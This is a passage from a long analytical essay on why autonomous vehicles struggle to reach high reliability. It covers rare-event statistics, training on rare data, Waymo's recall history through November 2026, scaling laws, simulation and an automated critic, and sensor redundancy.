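*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a blog post introducing Koopman's position paper on the subject, concludes that a "drive/fail/fix" process might never make a car acceptably safe. The car would also need to handle new situations and detect when it has encountered something unexpected. Koopman was not certain at the time that real-world driving has a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises. One of his slides describes the real world as heavy-tailed, with a question mark.

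In a recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that many rare situations are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car might reliably recognize pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. A thousand familiar elements can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so even if only a tiny fraction of these require unusual driving, there are many to handle, and changes in the world keep adding more.

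Some crash evidence seems to contradict the idea that rare situations dominate the remaining failures. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testing should cover basic competence as well as rare cases, especially because cars that run on a single large neural network can fail unpredictably in routine driving.

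That is good advice for testing, but it doesn't show that the remaining triggers are common. A car that crosses ten million ordinary intersections and misjudges one has met a rare trigger, even if the crash report describes clear weather and a dry road. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, and says that any mistake not caused by defective equipment is one by definition, so no crash record could prove him wrong.

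The model also predicts that common situations will cause most of the failures in an immature system. Liu and colleagues tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and estimated that it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as a human driver. One problem, which the developers fixed once they heard about it, was that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts.

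### Counting the situations seen only once

A developer can use the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once to estimate how much of the tail remains, without knowing *N* or any of the individual rates. This method is called Good-Turing estimation.

In *n* miles, the chance of meeting a particular trigger exactly once is *pn*e^(−*pn*). Added up over the whole list, this gives the expected number of one-offs, which is *n* times the remaining failure rate in the fault-list formula. The estimate is therefore simply

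rate of meeting a new kind ≈ (kinds met exactly once) / *n*

For the list of 1,440 types, the fleet's log after 10 million miles should contain about 74 one-offs, or 7.4 per million miles, which matches the total in the table. After 100 million miles there would be about 200 one-offs, or 2 per million, so the number of one-offs can grow while the failure rate falls. The method works only if the log keeps counting a trigger after engineers have repaired the fault. Otherwise every repaired type would look like a one-off.

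The method would also distinguish Koopman's two cars, given enough miles. After 10 million miles, each car would have met about ten surprises, nearly all of kinds seen only once, and nobody could tell the cars apart. After 100 million miles, about 37 of the first car's 100 kinds of surprise would have occurred exactly once, while almost every surprise in the second car's log would still be the only one of its kind.

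The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of situation, which is hard to decide. A mattress on the road and a sofa on the road could be one kind or two, and an analyst who draws fine distinctions will find far more kinds that appear only once than one who groups situations broadly. The estimate also applies only to the roads and conditions in the log, and it measures how often new situations occur, not how dangerous they are.

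### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

In the model so far, encountering a fault once is enough to repair it. This is doubtful for software that learns from data, because one example among millions has very little influence on training. Liu and Feng describe this as a separate problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* and try to measure it.

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out which adjustment would improve performance on each one, and averages the results to get a direction called the gradient. With batches of 1,000 examples, a one-in-a-million event will appear in about one batch in 1,000.

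Liu and Feng consider a case in which the ordinary examples contribute nothing to the average in the long run, although each still adds random noise. Only the safety-critical examples help. A program could then set the contribution of every ordinary example to zero and still get the right direction on average, with much less noise. Their theorem says that using all the examples makes the variance at least 10^*r* times larger, where

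*r* = −log₁₀(share of examples that are safety-critical)

A preprint with the same title, Liu and Feng (2022), uses a share of one in a million. The variance is then at least a million times larger, and the program needs about a million times as many examples to average the noise down to the same level. The minimum variance is inversely proportional to the share, so halving the share doubles it. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they express it in terms of *r*, which is a logarithm.

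Training only on the critical examples would help, but someone has to identify them first. According to the preprint, crashes alone may not be enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, whereas Liu and Feng say the ratio for safety-critical perception is often more than a million to 1. Critical examples also become rarer as the car improves.

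Liu and Feng think that the main problem is rarity, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. Koopman's first car supports this view for training. It has only 100 kinds of surprise and no heavy tail, but a billion miles still provides only about ten examples of each. But predicting how many failures will remain after a billion miles requires knowing the shape of the tail, as the second car shows.

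The theorem's least convincing assumption is that ordinary driving contributes nothing. Liu and Feng say that a contribution close to zero would give a similar result, but a network that learns from everyday traffic how cyclists move has surely learned something it will need when a cyclist swerves in front of the car. They also say that their other assumption, about the size of the gradients, holds best at the start of training.

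### What if the car can generalise?

One possible reply to both arguments is that a model able to generalise need not encounter every case separately. Liu and Feng themselves list better generalisation and reasoning as a possible solution. They note that people usually learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, and that models trained on large amounts of text and images can reason about a wide range of scenes, though these models also make things up. The comparison understates human experience a little, since a learner driver has already spent many years watching how the world works, though a model trained on a large share of the internet's pictures may have a similar advantage.

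Generalisation means that one repair removes many faults. Suppose the second car's 100,000 kinds of surprise belong to 100 families of 1,000, and that training on any member of a family fixes all of it. Each family turns up once every 100 million miles. The second car is then equivalent to the first for testing and repair, and a billion miles is enough. Koopman and his critics could therefore agree on how many kinds of surprise there are and how rare each is, but still disagree about how much a car learns from each one it meets.

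Koopman accepts that people deal with novelty well. He describes seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowing down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin to see, and he would have caught the leash if he had driven between them. Slowing down when a scene looks wrong protects drivers from many kinds of danger they haven't identified. He doubts that autonomous cars can do the same, because machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in unfamiliar situations.

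Developers could test this by setting aside several related kinds of situation, training the car on one of them, and seeing whether it also fails less often in the others. If each kind is a separate fault, the car's failure rate in the others should hardly change.

They could also record how often the car handles a situation safely the first time it meets it. The rate of failures in new situations is the rate at which the car meets them, which the Good-Turing method estimates, times the chance that it fails in each one. A car that met a new situation every million miles but handled 99 out of 100 of them safely would average 100 million miles between these failures. If cars are getting better at generalising, that chance of failure should fall from one software version to the next, even if new situations remain as common.

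Entering a new city is a rougher test of whether the car has to learn each case separately. If it does, its failure rate should jump when it arrives, although a developer can hide the jump by starting with easy streets.

Outsiders have little of the data needed for any of these tests. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of rare driving situations and noted that the leading companies keep much of their methodology private. Public crash totals can't show whether a car generalises well or had few faults to begin with, because the crash rate could fall in either case.

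## What happens when a known failure is repaired

The fault-list model assumes that engineers repair each fault completely the first time it occurs in the fleet. Real repairs take weeks or months, may remove only part of a fault, and sometimes create a new one. Waymo's safety recalls are an unusually detailed record of this work, because a company that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect in a filing with NHTSA.

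### The repair cycle

Someone first has to notice the failure. Waymo monitors its own fleet, but police officers, passengers and journalists find some failures too. Engineers then work out which part of the software went wrong and whether other incidents have the same cause. If the failure is dangerous, the company may restrict its cars until a repair is ready, for example by keeping them off freeways. After changing the software, engineers run regression tests, which repeat situations that the old version handled correctly to check that the new one still does. The company then releases the new version to a few cars and, if nothing goes wrong, to the rest.

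The fault can keep causing failures until the release is complete. If it causes one failure every 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will have one about every two and a half weeks. If the repair takes six weeks, the company should expect two or three more failures before it is finished. An interim restriction that keeps the cars away from the trigger prevents some of these failures but reduces service.

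Driverless cars in a fleet share their software, so a fault in one is usually present in all of them. *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* (Cuthbertson, 2024) describes an example from Phoenix in December 2023. A Waymo hit a pickup truck that was being towed facing backwards, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. The truck was angled across two lanes, and the software mispredicted how it would move. A second human driver would probably have got past the truck even if the first had misjudged it.

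A repair prompted by one car's mistake can also improve every car in the fleet. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can update thousands of vehicles in under two weeks without waiting for owners to visit a dealer.

### When a repair removes only part of a fault

The fix effectiveness factor is the share of a fault's failure rate that a repair removes. If a fault causes 10 failures per million miles before a repair and 2 afterwards, the factor is 0.8. The fault-list model uses a factor of 1.

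Suppose instead that every repair has a factor of *f*, and that engineers work on each fault only once. The expected failure rate after *n* miles is then

(1 − *f*) × *R*₀ + *f* × *R*(*n*)

where *R*₀ is the starting rate and *R*(*n*) is the rate that perfect repairs would have produced. The table applies this to the invented list of 1,440 fault types. It also includes a case in which engineers try again every time a fault recurs, and each attempt removes 80% of whatever is left. The figures are failures per million miles.

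| Repairs | At the start | After 1 million miles | After 10 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole fault | 144 | 24 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| Remove 80%, repeated after each recurrence | 144 | 34 | 11 | 3.2 |
| Remove 80%, one attempt only | 144 | 48 | 35 | 30 |

Repeated partial repairs slow the improvement without stopping it. The fleet needs about 216 million miles, instead of 100 million, to reach 2.0 failures per million miles. But if each fault gets only one repair attempt, the failure rate can never fall below 29 per million miles, however far the fleet drives. A single repair that is 80% effective allows at most a fivefold improvement, which is less than one nine (a tenfold improvement). Gaining two nines would require repairs that are at least 99% effective.

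A partial repair does limited harm if the company notices when the fault comes back. That can be difficult, because the same fault may cause a failure that looks different from the first, and a different fault may cause one that looks identical.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and stay stopped until its red lights go off and its stop arm folds away. Stopped school buses are common, but one of Waymo's faults appeared only in some encounters with them. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a software release with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated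 that it was in the way and drove on too early.

The older feature had not caused this problem before. An update created the fault. Regression tests are supposed to catch such faults, but they could have caught this one only if they had included the right kind of encounter with a school bus.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of a Waymo that came out of a side street and passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and its safety committee decided on 30 October to release a repair outside the normal schedule. All 3,067 affected vehicles had the repair by 17 November. Waymo did not decide to call this a recall until 2 December, after its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall filing mentions no interim restriction, so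 Waymo seems not to have reduced service while it made the repair. However, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were loading and unloading, according to The Robot Report.

The violations continued after the repair. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The fault from August 2025 may have played no part in this. A repair can remove one fault completely and leave other causes of the same dangerous behaviour.

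In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's recall remedy for school bus safety violations was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

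Neither statement is enough to calculate the fix effectiveness. The cars drove with the fault for about two months before the repair was complete, and nearly a year has passed since then. If they met six times as many stopped school buses in the longer period, they would have more incidents after the repair than before it, even if the repair removed 80% of the failure rate.

Waymo's reply has a similar weakness, because a citation requires somebody to catch the car. The first case that Waymo's monitoring found did not lead to one. Schools also close for much of the summer. Still, the bus in the January incident carried cameras to record vehicles that pass it, so several months without a citation is some evidence of improvement. The November 2025 repair did not end the violations, but Waymo's later changes may have reduced them a lot.

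### Closed freeway lanes

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Most freeway driving is more orderly than city driving, but crews sometimes close a lane or ramp with signs and cones, and a car that misses them may reach people working on foot.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such events. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had operational measures in place to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. This time Waymo blamed software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

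Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, reported that the company had suspended freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami just before a holiday weekend. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed new software as part of a recall of 3,871 vehicles. The software made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and slowed the cars when they might be in one. It also expanded what remote assistance could do if a car still entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but later in the Bay Area. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, wrote on 30 July that freeway rides there would resume within days, about ten weeks after they had stopped.

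The repair did not prevent further closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three happened after Waymo had tightened its operating limits on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo says that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

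On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV noted that the November incidents followed a restriction and corrective action earlier in the year, and said the ban would last until Waymo demonstrated an effective fix.

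The department also cited a Waymo that briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass police officers during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police anyway.

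Waymo then suspended freeway service in the rest of the country. It had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet, and was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of November.

The cars had 13 incidents within about 40 days before the June repair and 11 within a similar period in the autumn. How much the repair reduced the failure rate depends on how far the cars drove on freeways in each period. If they drove equally far in both, the repair cut the rate by about 15%. If they drove twice as far in the autumn, it cut the rate by 58%. An 80% cut would require them to have driven more than four times as far in the autumn.

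These percentages are very uncertain, partly because incidents came in clusters. The 13 earlier incidents happened on three dates, and cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, so there were far fewer independent tests than incidents. Waymo also restricted freeway driving for part of the earlier period, and the November filing may define the problem more broadly, because it covers lanes closed by patrol or construction vehicles as well as by cones. A broader definition would make the June repair look worse than it was. But the state was right to treat the problem as unsolved, because people were still working in those lanes.

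### Flooded roads

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* places the flooding in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. The mistake was in how the software responded to the water it had detected. This failure requires dangerously deep flooding on a fairly fast road, which a fleet in dry cities might not encounter for years.

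The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May, and NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing that remedy.

The interim restriction, which affected certain roads at certain times, was not enough. About a month after introducing it, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and, as SFist reported, problems with cars driving into flooded areas. A company that can't predict where flooding will occur has to close much more of its service to keep its cars away from it.

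### Hand signals

The fault behind the other November recall first appeared in a crash on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then blocked the car's view of the officer. Once they had cleared, the car moved forward without a signal to go and collided with another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong, the software had recognised the officer's command but did not reliably keep following it while the officer was out of sight.

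Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a report that Waymo filed in May on what appears to be the same collision. The crash happened in Austin while the Waymo was travelling at 8 mph. No injuries were reported, and both vehicles were towed away. In the narrative, Waymo mentioned that police were directing traffic but not that an officer had signalled its vehicle to stop. A reader in May would have had trouble identifying the fault that Waymo described in November.

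Waymo started sending out a repair in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. It finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The first cars received the repair about four months after the crash, compared with 44 days after the first known event for the school-bus fault and 66 days for freeway construction zones. Published accounts of this case describe no interim restriction, and surface-street service continued. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 70 million miles in those four months.

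It is too early to know whether this repair worked. Waymo has identified only one collision caused by the fault, although it had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June. Even if the repair had done nothing, the fleet would probably drive for more than a year before another such collision. Waymo could find out much sooner by measuring how often its cars start moving while an officer who told them to stop is hidden from view, since most of those mistakes will not end in a crash.

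### What recalls can show

The number of recalled vehicles is a poor measure of reliability. Waymo's five recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 total 19,705 vehicles, but its driverless fleet has only about 4,500. The total exceeds the fleet size because each recall covers nearly every car that uses the software, regardless of how often the fault has appeared.

Counting recalls is not much better. Roads & Bridges called the June recall Waymo's sixth, and the two in November would make eight. But a growing fleet encounters more rare situations even if its failure rate is falling. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles fell. Recalls have no common denominator like miles driven. The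 freeway fault should be measured against the number of closed lanes the cars encountered, and the bus fault against the number of stopped school buses.

The date of a recall can also be misleading, because the recall may come after the repair. Waymo decided on the school-bus recall two weeks after finishing the repair. An earlier recall, over collisions with gates and chains, has a 2025 number in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* but covered software that predated a November 2024 release. A chart of recalls by date would therefore show when companies and regulators agreed to call something a defect, which may be months after it stopped causing problems.

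Comparisons between companies are harder still. A company has much discretion over when to call unwanted behaviour a safety defect, at least until NHTSA intervenes. Waymo decided on a recall after considering how often people illegally pass school buses, but another company might not have done so with the same figures. Companies also have different chances of finding faults. In a supervised Tesla, the driver may brake before the car passes a school bus, leaving nothing for the police to report. A competitor's small driverless fleet will never enter a closed freeway lane if it stays off freeways. Fewer recalls at Tesla or Zoox would therefore be poor evidence that their software was more reliable than Waymo's.

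Recalls give outsiders a list of specific failures to follow over time. For the freeway fault, this was enough to show that the June repair had not solved the problem, even without a failure rate. Outsiders could measure how much the repair helped only if Waymo published how many closed lanes its cars encountered and how many they entered, both before and after the update.

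## How developers lower the failure rate, and what it costs

Fixing faults one at a time as they appear on the road is slow, so developers also try to remove many at once, including some that have not yet appeared. They train models on more driving data, use simulation to find rare faults early, and add redundant components so that a single mistake does not cause a crash.

### More data and computation

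A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its developer spends more data or computation on training. Researchers first studied such laws closely in language models. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, looked for one in driving. The team, which works at Waymo, built models that take in five seconds of traffic, along with the road layout and traffic lights, and predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once. The training data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by safety drivers. (Waymo's driverless fleet now covers that distance in about ten days.)

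A fixed computation budget can train a large model on few examples or a small one on many. To find the best balance, the team trained 84 models at seven budgets, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable parameters. The best model size grew in proportion to computation to the power of 0.63, and the best number of examples in proportion to computation to the power of 0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. At a given budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it easier to run in a car.

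At the best balance, the prediction error fits a power law plus a constant:

error = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *L*

Here *C* is the computation and *L* is a floor that no amount of computation removes. Some of the floor may be unavoidable, since nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do. But Baniodeh and colleagues suspect much of it comes from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and simplified sensor information.

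A low prediction error doesn't guarantee good driving. An open-loop test compares the model's predicted path with what a human driver did in a recording, so a bad prediction doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and a small steering error changes its later inputs. The team's models also failed less often in 30-second closed-loop scenarios as computation increased, along a similar curve. But a scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so a model could improve its score by matching the human's pace more closely, without causing fewer collisions.

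The technical report warns that its budgets, which span little more than a hundredfold range, are too close together to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), goes further and says the results suggest that more data and computation can improve real-world performance. That is plausible, but all the closed-loop tests took place in simulation.

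### The price of each further percent

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the constants needed to work out what an improvement costs. At the chipmaker NVIDIA, they trained a model that turns camera images directly into a path, using datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours. Their main measure was the distance between the car's predicted position three seconds ahead and the place where the human driver actually went. If the error with 16 hours of data is set to 1, the fitted curve for *h* hours is

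error = 1.358 × *h*^(−0.396) + 0.543

At 8,192 hours, the first term has fallen to 0.038 and the total is 0.581. Unlimited data would remove only the first term, about 6.6% of the remaining error. The hours in the table are the team's estimates, and the costs assume an invented price of $50 an hour for a car and driver.

| Further cut in error | Extra hours of driving | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
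| 1% | 4,000 | $0.2 million |
| 3% | 29,000 | $1.5 million |
| 5% | 273,000 | $13.7 million |
| 7% | impossible on this curve | |

Even these estimates are probably optimistic. A curve fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours of data to reach a level of error that actually took 8,192 hours.

A larger model needs less data to reach the same performance, but more computation. With an image network about twice the size, the system needed about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller one's performance at 8,192 hours. At an exponent of 0.396, halving the removable part of the error takes 2^(1/0.396), or 5.8, times as much data. If model and data grow together in the proportions that Baniodeh and colleagues found, this takes roughly 50 times the computation. A tenfold cut would take 335 times the data and about 550,000 times the computation. These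 figures combine exponents from two systems, so they indicate only the general scale.

### Why a lower average can hide rare failures

None of these curves measures crashes. In NVIDIA's data, 91.8% of examples are lane keeping, 5.2% are turns and 3% are lane changes, so the average error mostly reflects how precisely the model follows a lane. With 8,192 hours of data, that average was 0.91 metres. If the model overlooked a stopped truck in one example out of a million, and its prediction was 20 metres off, the mistake would add 0.00002 metres to the average, or about 0.002%. Fixing it would not visibly improve the average, but slightly smoother lane keeping would.

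Closed-loop and open-loop results diverged widely in tests by Naumann and colleagues. On simulated highways with little traffic, the car's mean distance before leaving the road rose until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km. The open-loop error kept falling while the data grew another 32-fold. The team attributes the plateau partly to a known weakness of imitation learning, in which small errors carry the car into positions the human drivers were never in, such as halfway out of a lane, so the model has no examples of how to recover. Waymo's models did improve in closed-loop tests, but they had different inputs and a different definition of failure.

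Adding examples of scenarios that a model handles badly can be more effective than collecting more data of every kind. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) sorted 2 million driving examples into 23 types of scenario and picked two that its model handled badly. One of them, joining a main road from a side road, had only 643 examples. Raising this to 2,569 while keeping the total amount of data constant cut the error in that scenario by about a quarter. The paper's scaling curve for the whole dataset has an exponent of 0.188, so a similar cut in the average error would take about four times as much data, or 6 million more examples, compared with the 1,926 added to this scenario. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also concludes that adding rare scenarios works better than sampling at random.

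Developers can add only the scenarios they think of, but the 2024 experiments provide some evidence that a model can generalise to situations it has never met. The researchers removed two types of scenario from the training data and tested the model on them. One was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. A model trained on 50,000 examples did worse in the missing scenarios than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million examples, the gap was much smaller, and the model steered around obstacles at highway speed more accurately than it drove in some familiar scenarios. It had apparently combined fast driving with avoiding obstacles at low speed, which it had learned separately. However, the test measured deviation from a human's path, not failures.

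### Simulation and automated critics

Simulation lets developers test their software on a rare situation thousands of times without waiting for it to happen on the road. The simplest kind replays a recording. Suppose a car cut in front of a Waymo, and engineers want to know how a new software version would have responded. If the new version brakes earlier, the recorded vehicle behind still moves as it originally did and may drive through the Waymo, so the replay is no longer realistic from that moment. In closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react, so the one behind brakes too.

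Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls replay insufficient for this reason. Realistic reactions also allow reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results.

Developers can generate scenes as well as replay them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a system in which engineers start from a real street, use text prompts to change the weather or time of day, and specify the other road users and the traffic lights. The system then produces matching images and lidar (laser distance) data. In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model, a network that generates such scenes. Generated scenes could help with faults like the one behind the flood recall, because developers could produce thousands of flooded roads with different depths, speeds and light.

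The invented list of 1,440 fault types illustrates how much simulation could help. If simulation had removed 90% of the types at every level of rarity before the fleet started driving, the failure rate after 10 million miles would be 0.74 per million miles instead of 7.4. Without simulation, the fleet would need about 390 million miles to reach that rate. But the gain happens only once, and the growth exponent stays the same because the remaining tenth of the list has the same mix of rarities. Real simulators probably also remove a smaller share of the rarest faults, because their designers are least likely to have thought of them.

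Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, and its simulator has run tens of billions, far too many for people to review for bad driving. The company therefore built the Waymo Critic, an AI system that searches driving logs for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable behaviour. After the Critic flags an event, Waymo generates a better response, trains the driving software on it and tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem is gone. The new version then needs approval under the company's safety framework.

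Waymo says that without a good critic the software risks "grading its own homework". An automated critic is most useful when its mistakes differ from the driver's, but Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic are all adapted from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, so some of that risk remains. If this network has wrongly learned that a police officer's command no longer applies once the officer is out of sight, the car would drive off and the Critic might approve.

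A simulator also contains only what its designers put in or what it learned from their data. A simulator with no police in it would never have produced Waymo's hand-signal crash, even over billions of miles. Waymo says that no amount of simulation or driving with a test driver can replicate what its cars encounter when they drive on their own. Waymo has an obvious interest in saying so because it has the most driverless miles. But its recalls support the point, since simulation did not prevent those faults from reaching public roads.

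### Learning a new city from its map

Simulation could also make it cheaper to enter a new city, where developers usually start by recording people driving. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to do without these recordings in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. In one experiment, they took a model trained to imitate drivers in Boston and built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. Every car in the simulator ran a copy of the model. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Another penalty kept the model's driving close to the human style it had learned in Boston.

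Singapore drives on the left, and the unadapted model succeeded in only 42% of the test scenes. After training in the simulator, it succeeded in over 90%. It also drove more like real Singapore drivers, though the team used recordings of them only for evaluation.

Each scene lasted nine seconds, and success meant getting close to the destination within that time. A success rate a little over 90% is about one nine of reliability per scene, so the method speeds up the earliest part of the adaptation, when nines are easiest to gain. It also assumes that much of the difference between cities is visible on a map. The other simulated drivers are copies of the model, so they won't have local habits unless the road layout produces them. If a developer used the method to move a car from Singapore to Boston, the car could learn to drive on the right, but neither the map nor the rewards would teach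 it to stop for a school bus.

### How redundancy multiplies, and what limits it

With redundancy, engineers accept that each component will sometimes fail and add another to cover for it. Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting hazards, A and B, and brakes if either one detects something. It misses a hazard only if both channels do:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

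If the channels are independent, a miss by A makes a miss by B no more likely, so the second factor is B's usual miss rate. Two such channels that each miss one hazard in 1,000 will both miss one in a million, so three nines from each channel make six. By Karpathy's rule of constant work per nine, building the two channels takes the same work as getting a single channel to six nines. By the tenfold rule, the single channel would take 500 times as much work as the pair.

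Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, bases its approach to driverless cars on multiplying the failure probabilities of two separate systems. It has developed one perception system using only cameras and another using only radar and lidar, each intended to be able to guide the car alone. Together, two moderately reliable systems could make the car very reliable, and the company could test each against a much lower reliability target.

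Two systems' chances of failure can be multiplied for each hazard, but their failure rates per hour or per mile can't be multiplied directly. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours cause a crash only if their failures overlap, and the chance of that depends on how long each failure lasts.

Real channels are rarely independent, because some conditions affect both. Let *c* be the share of each channel's misses that come from a common cause, and let *p* be the chance that a channel misses a hazard. Then

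P(both miss) = *cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Combined misses if each channel misses 1 in 1,000 | If each misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 9.1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 100,000 |

If one channel has a miss rate of *p*, and a fraction *c* of its misses have causes that also affect the second channel, those common causes alone produce a miss rate of *cp*. Adding the second channel therefore can't reduce misses by more than a factor of 1/*c*. If 10% of misses have a common cause, the second channel adds at most one nine of reliability. Improving both channels tenfold then reduces the system's misses only about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for independent channels. Once common causes produce most of the remaining misses, engineers achieve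 more by removing those causes than by adding a third channel that shares them.

The hand-signal crash is an example of a common cause, since vehicles that hide an officer's gestures from a camera also hide them from lidar. Common causes can also arise in software. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a dangerous one. But if the perception system misses a pedestrian, the planner and the checking layer may both treat the path as clear.

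### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

The best-known dispute about redundancy in driverless cars is about sensors. Waymo uses cameras to read signs and traffic lights, lidar to measure shapes and distances precisely, and radar to track speeds and see through heavy rain, fog or dust. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says the company found during training that visibility was far better with all three than with any of them removed. The article gives no failure rates for this comparison, and it notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo.

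Tesla relies on cameras alone, with a single network that turns images into driving commands. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and sufficiently good software should be enough. He adds that extra sensors can make a car less safe when they disagree, because the software has to choose which one to use. Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car Tesla sells, and those cars can supply a lot of driving data.

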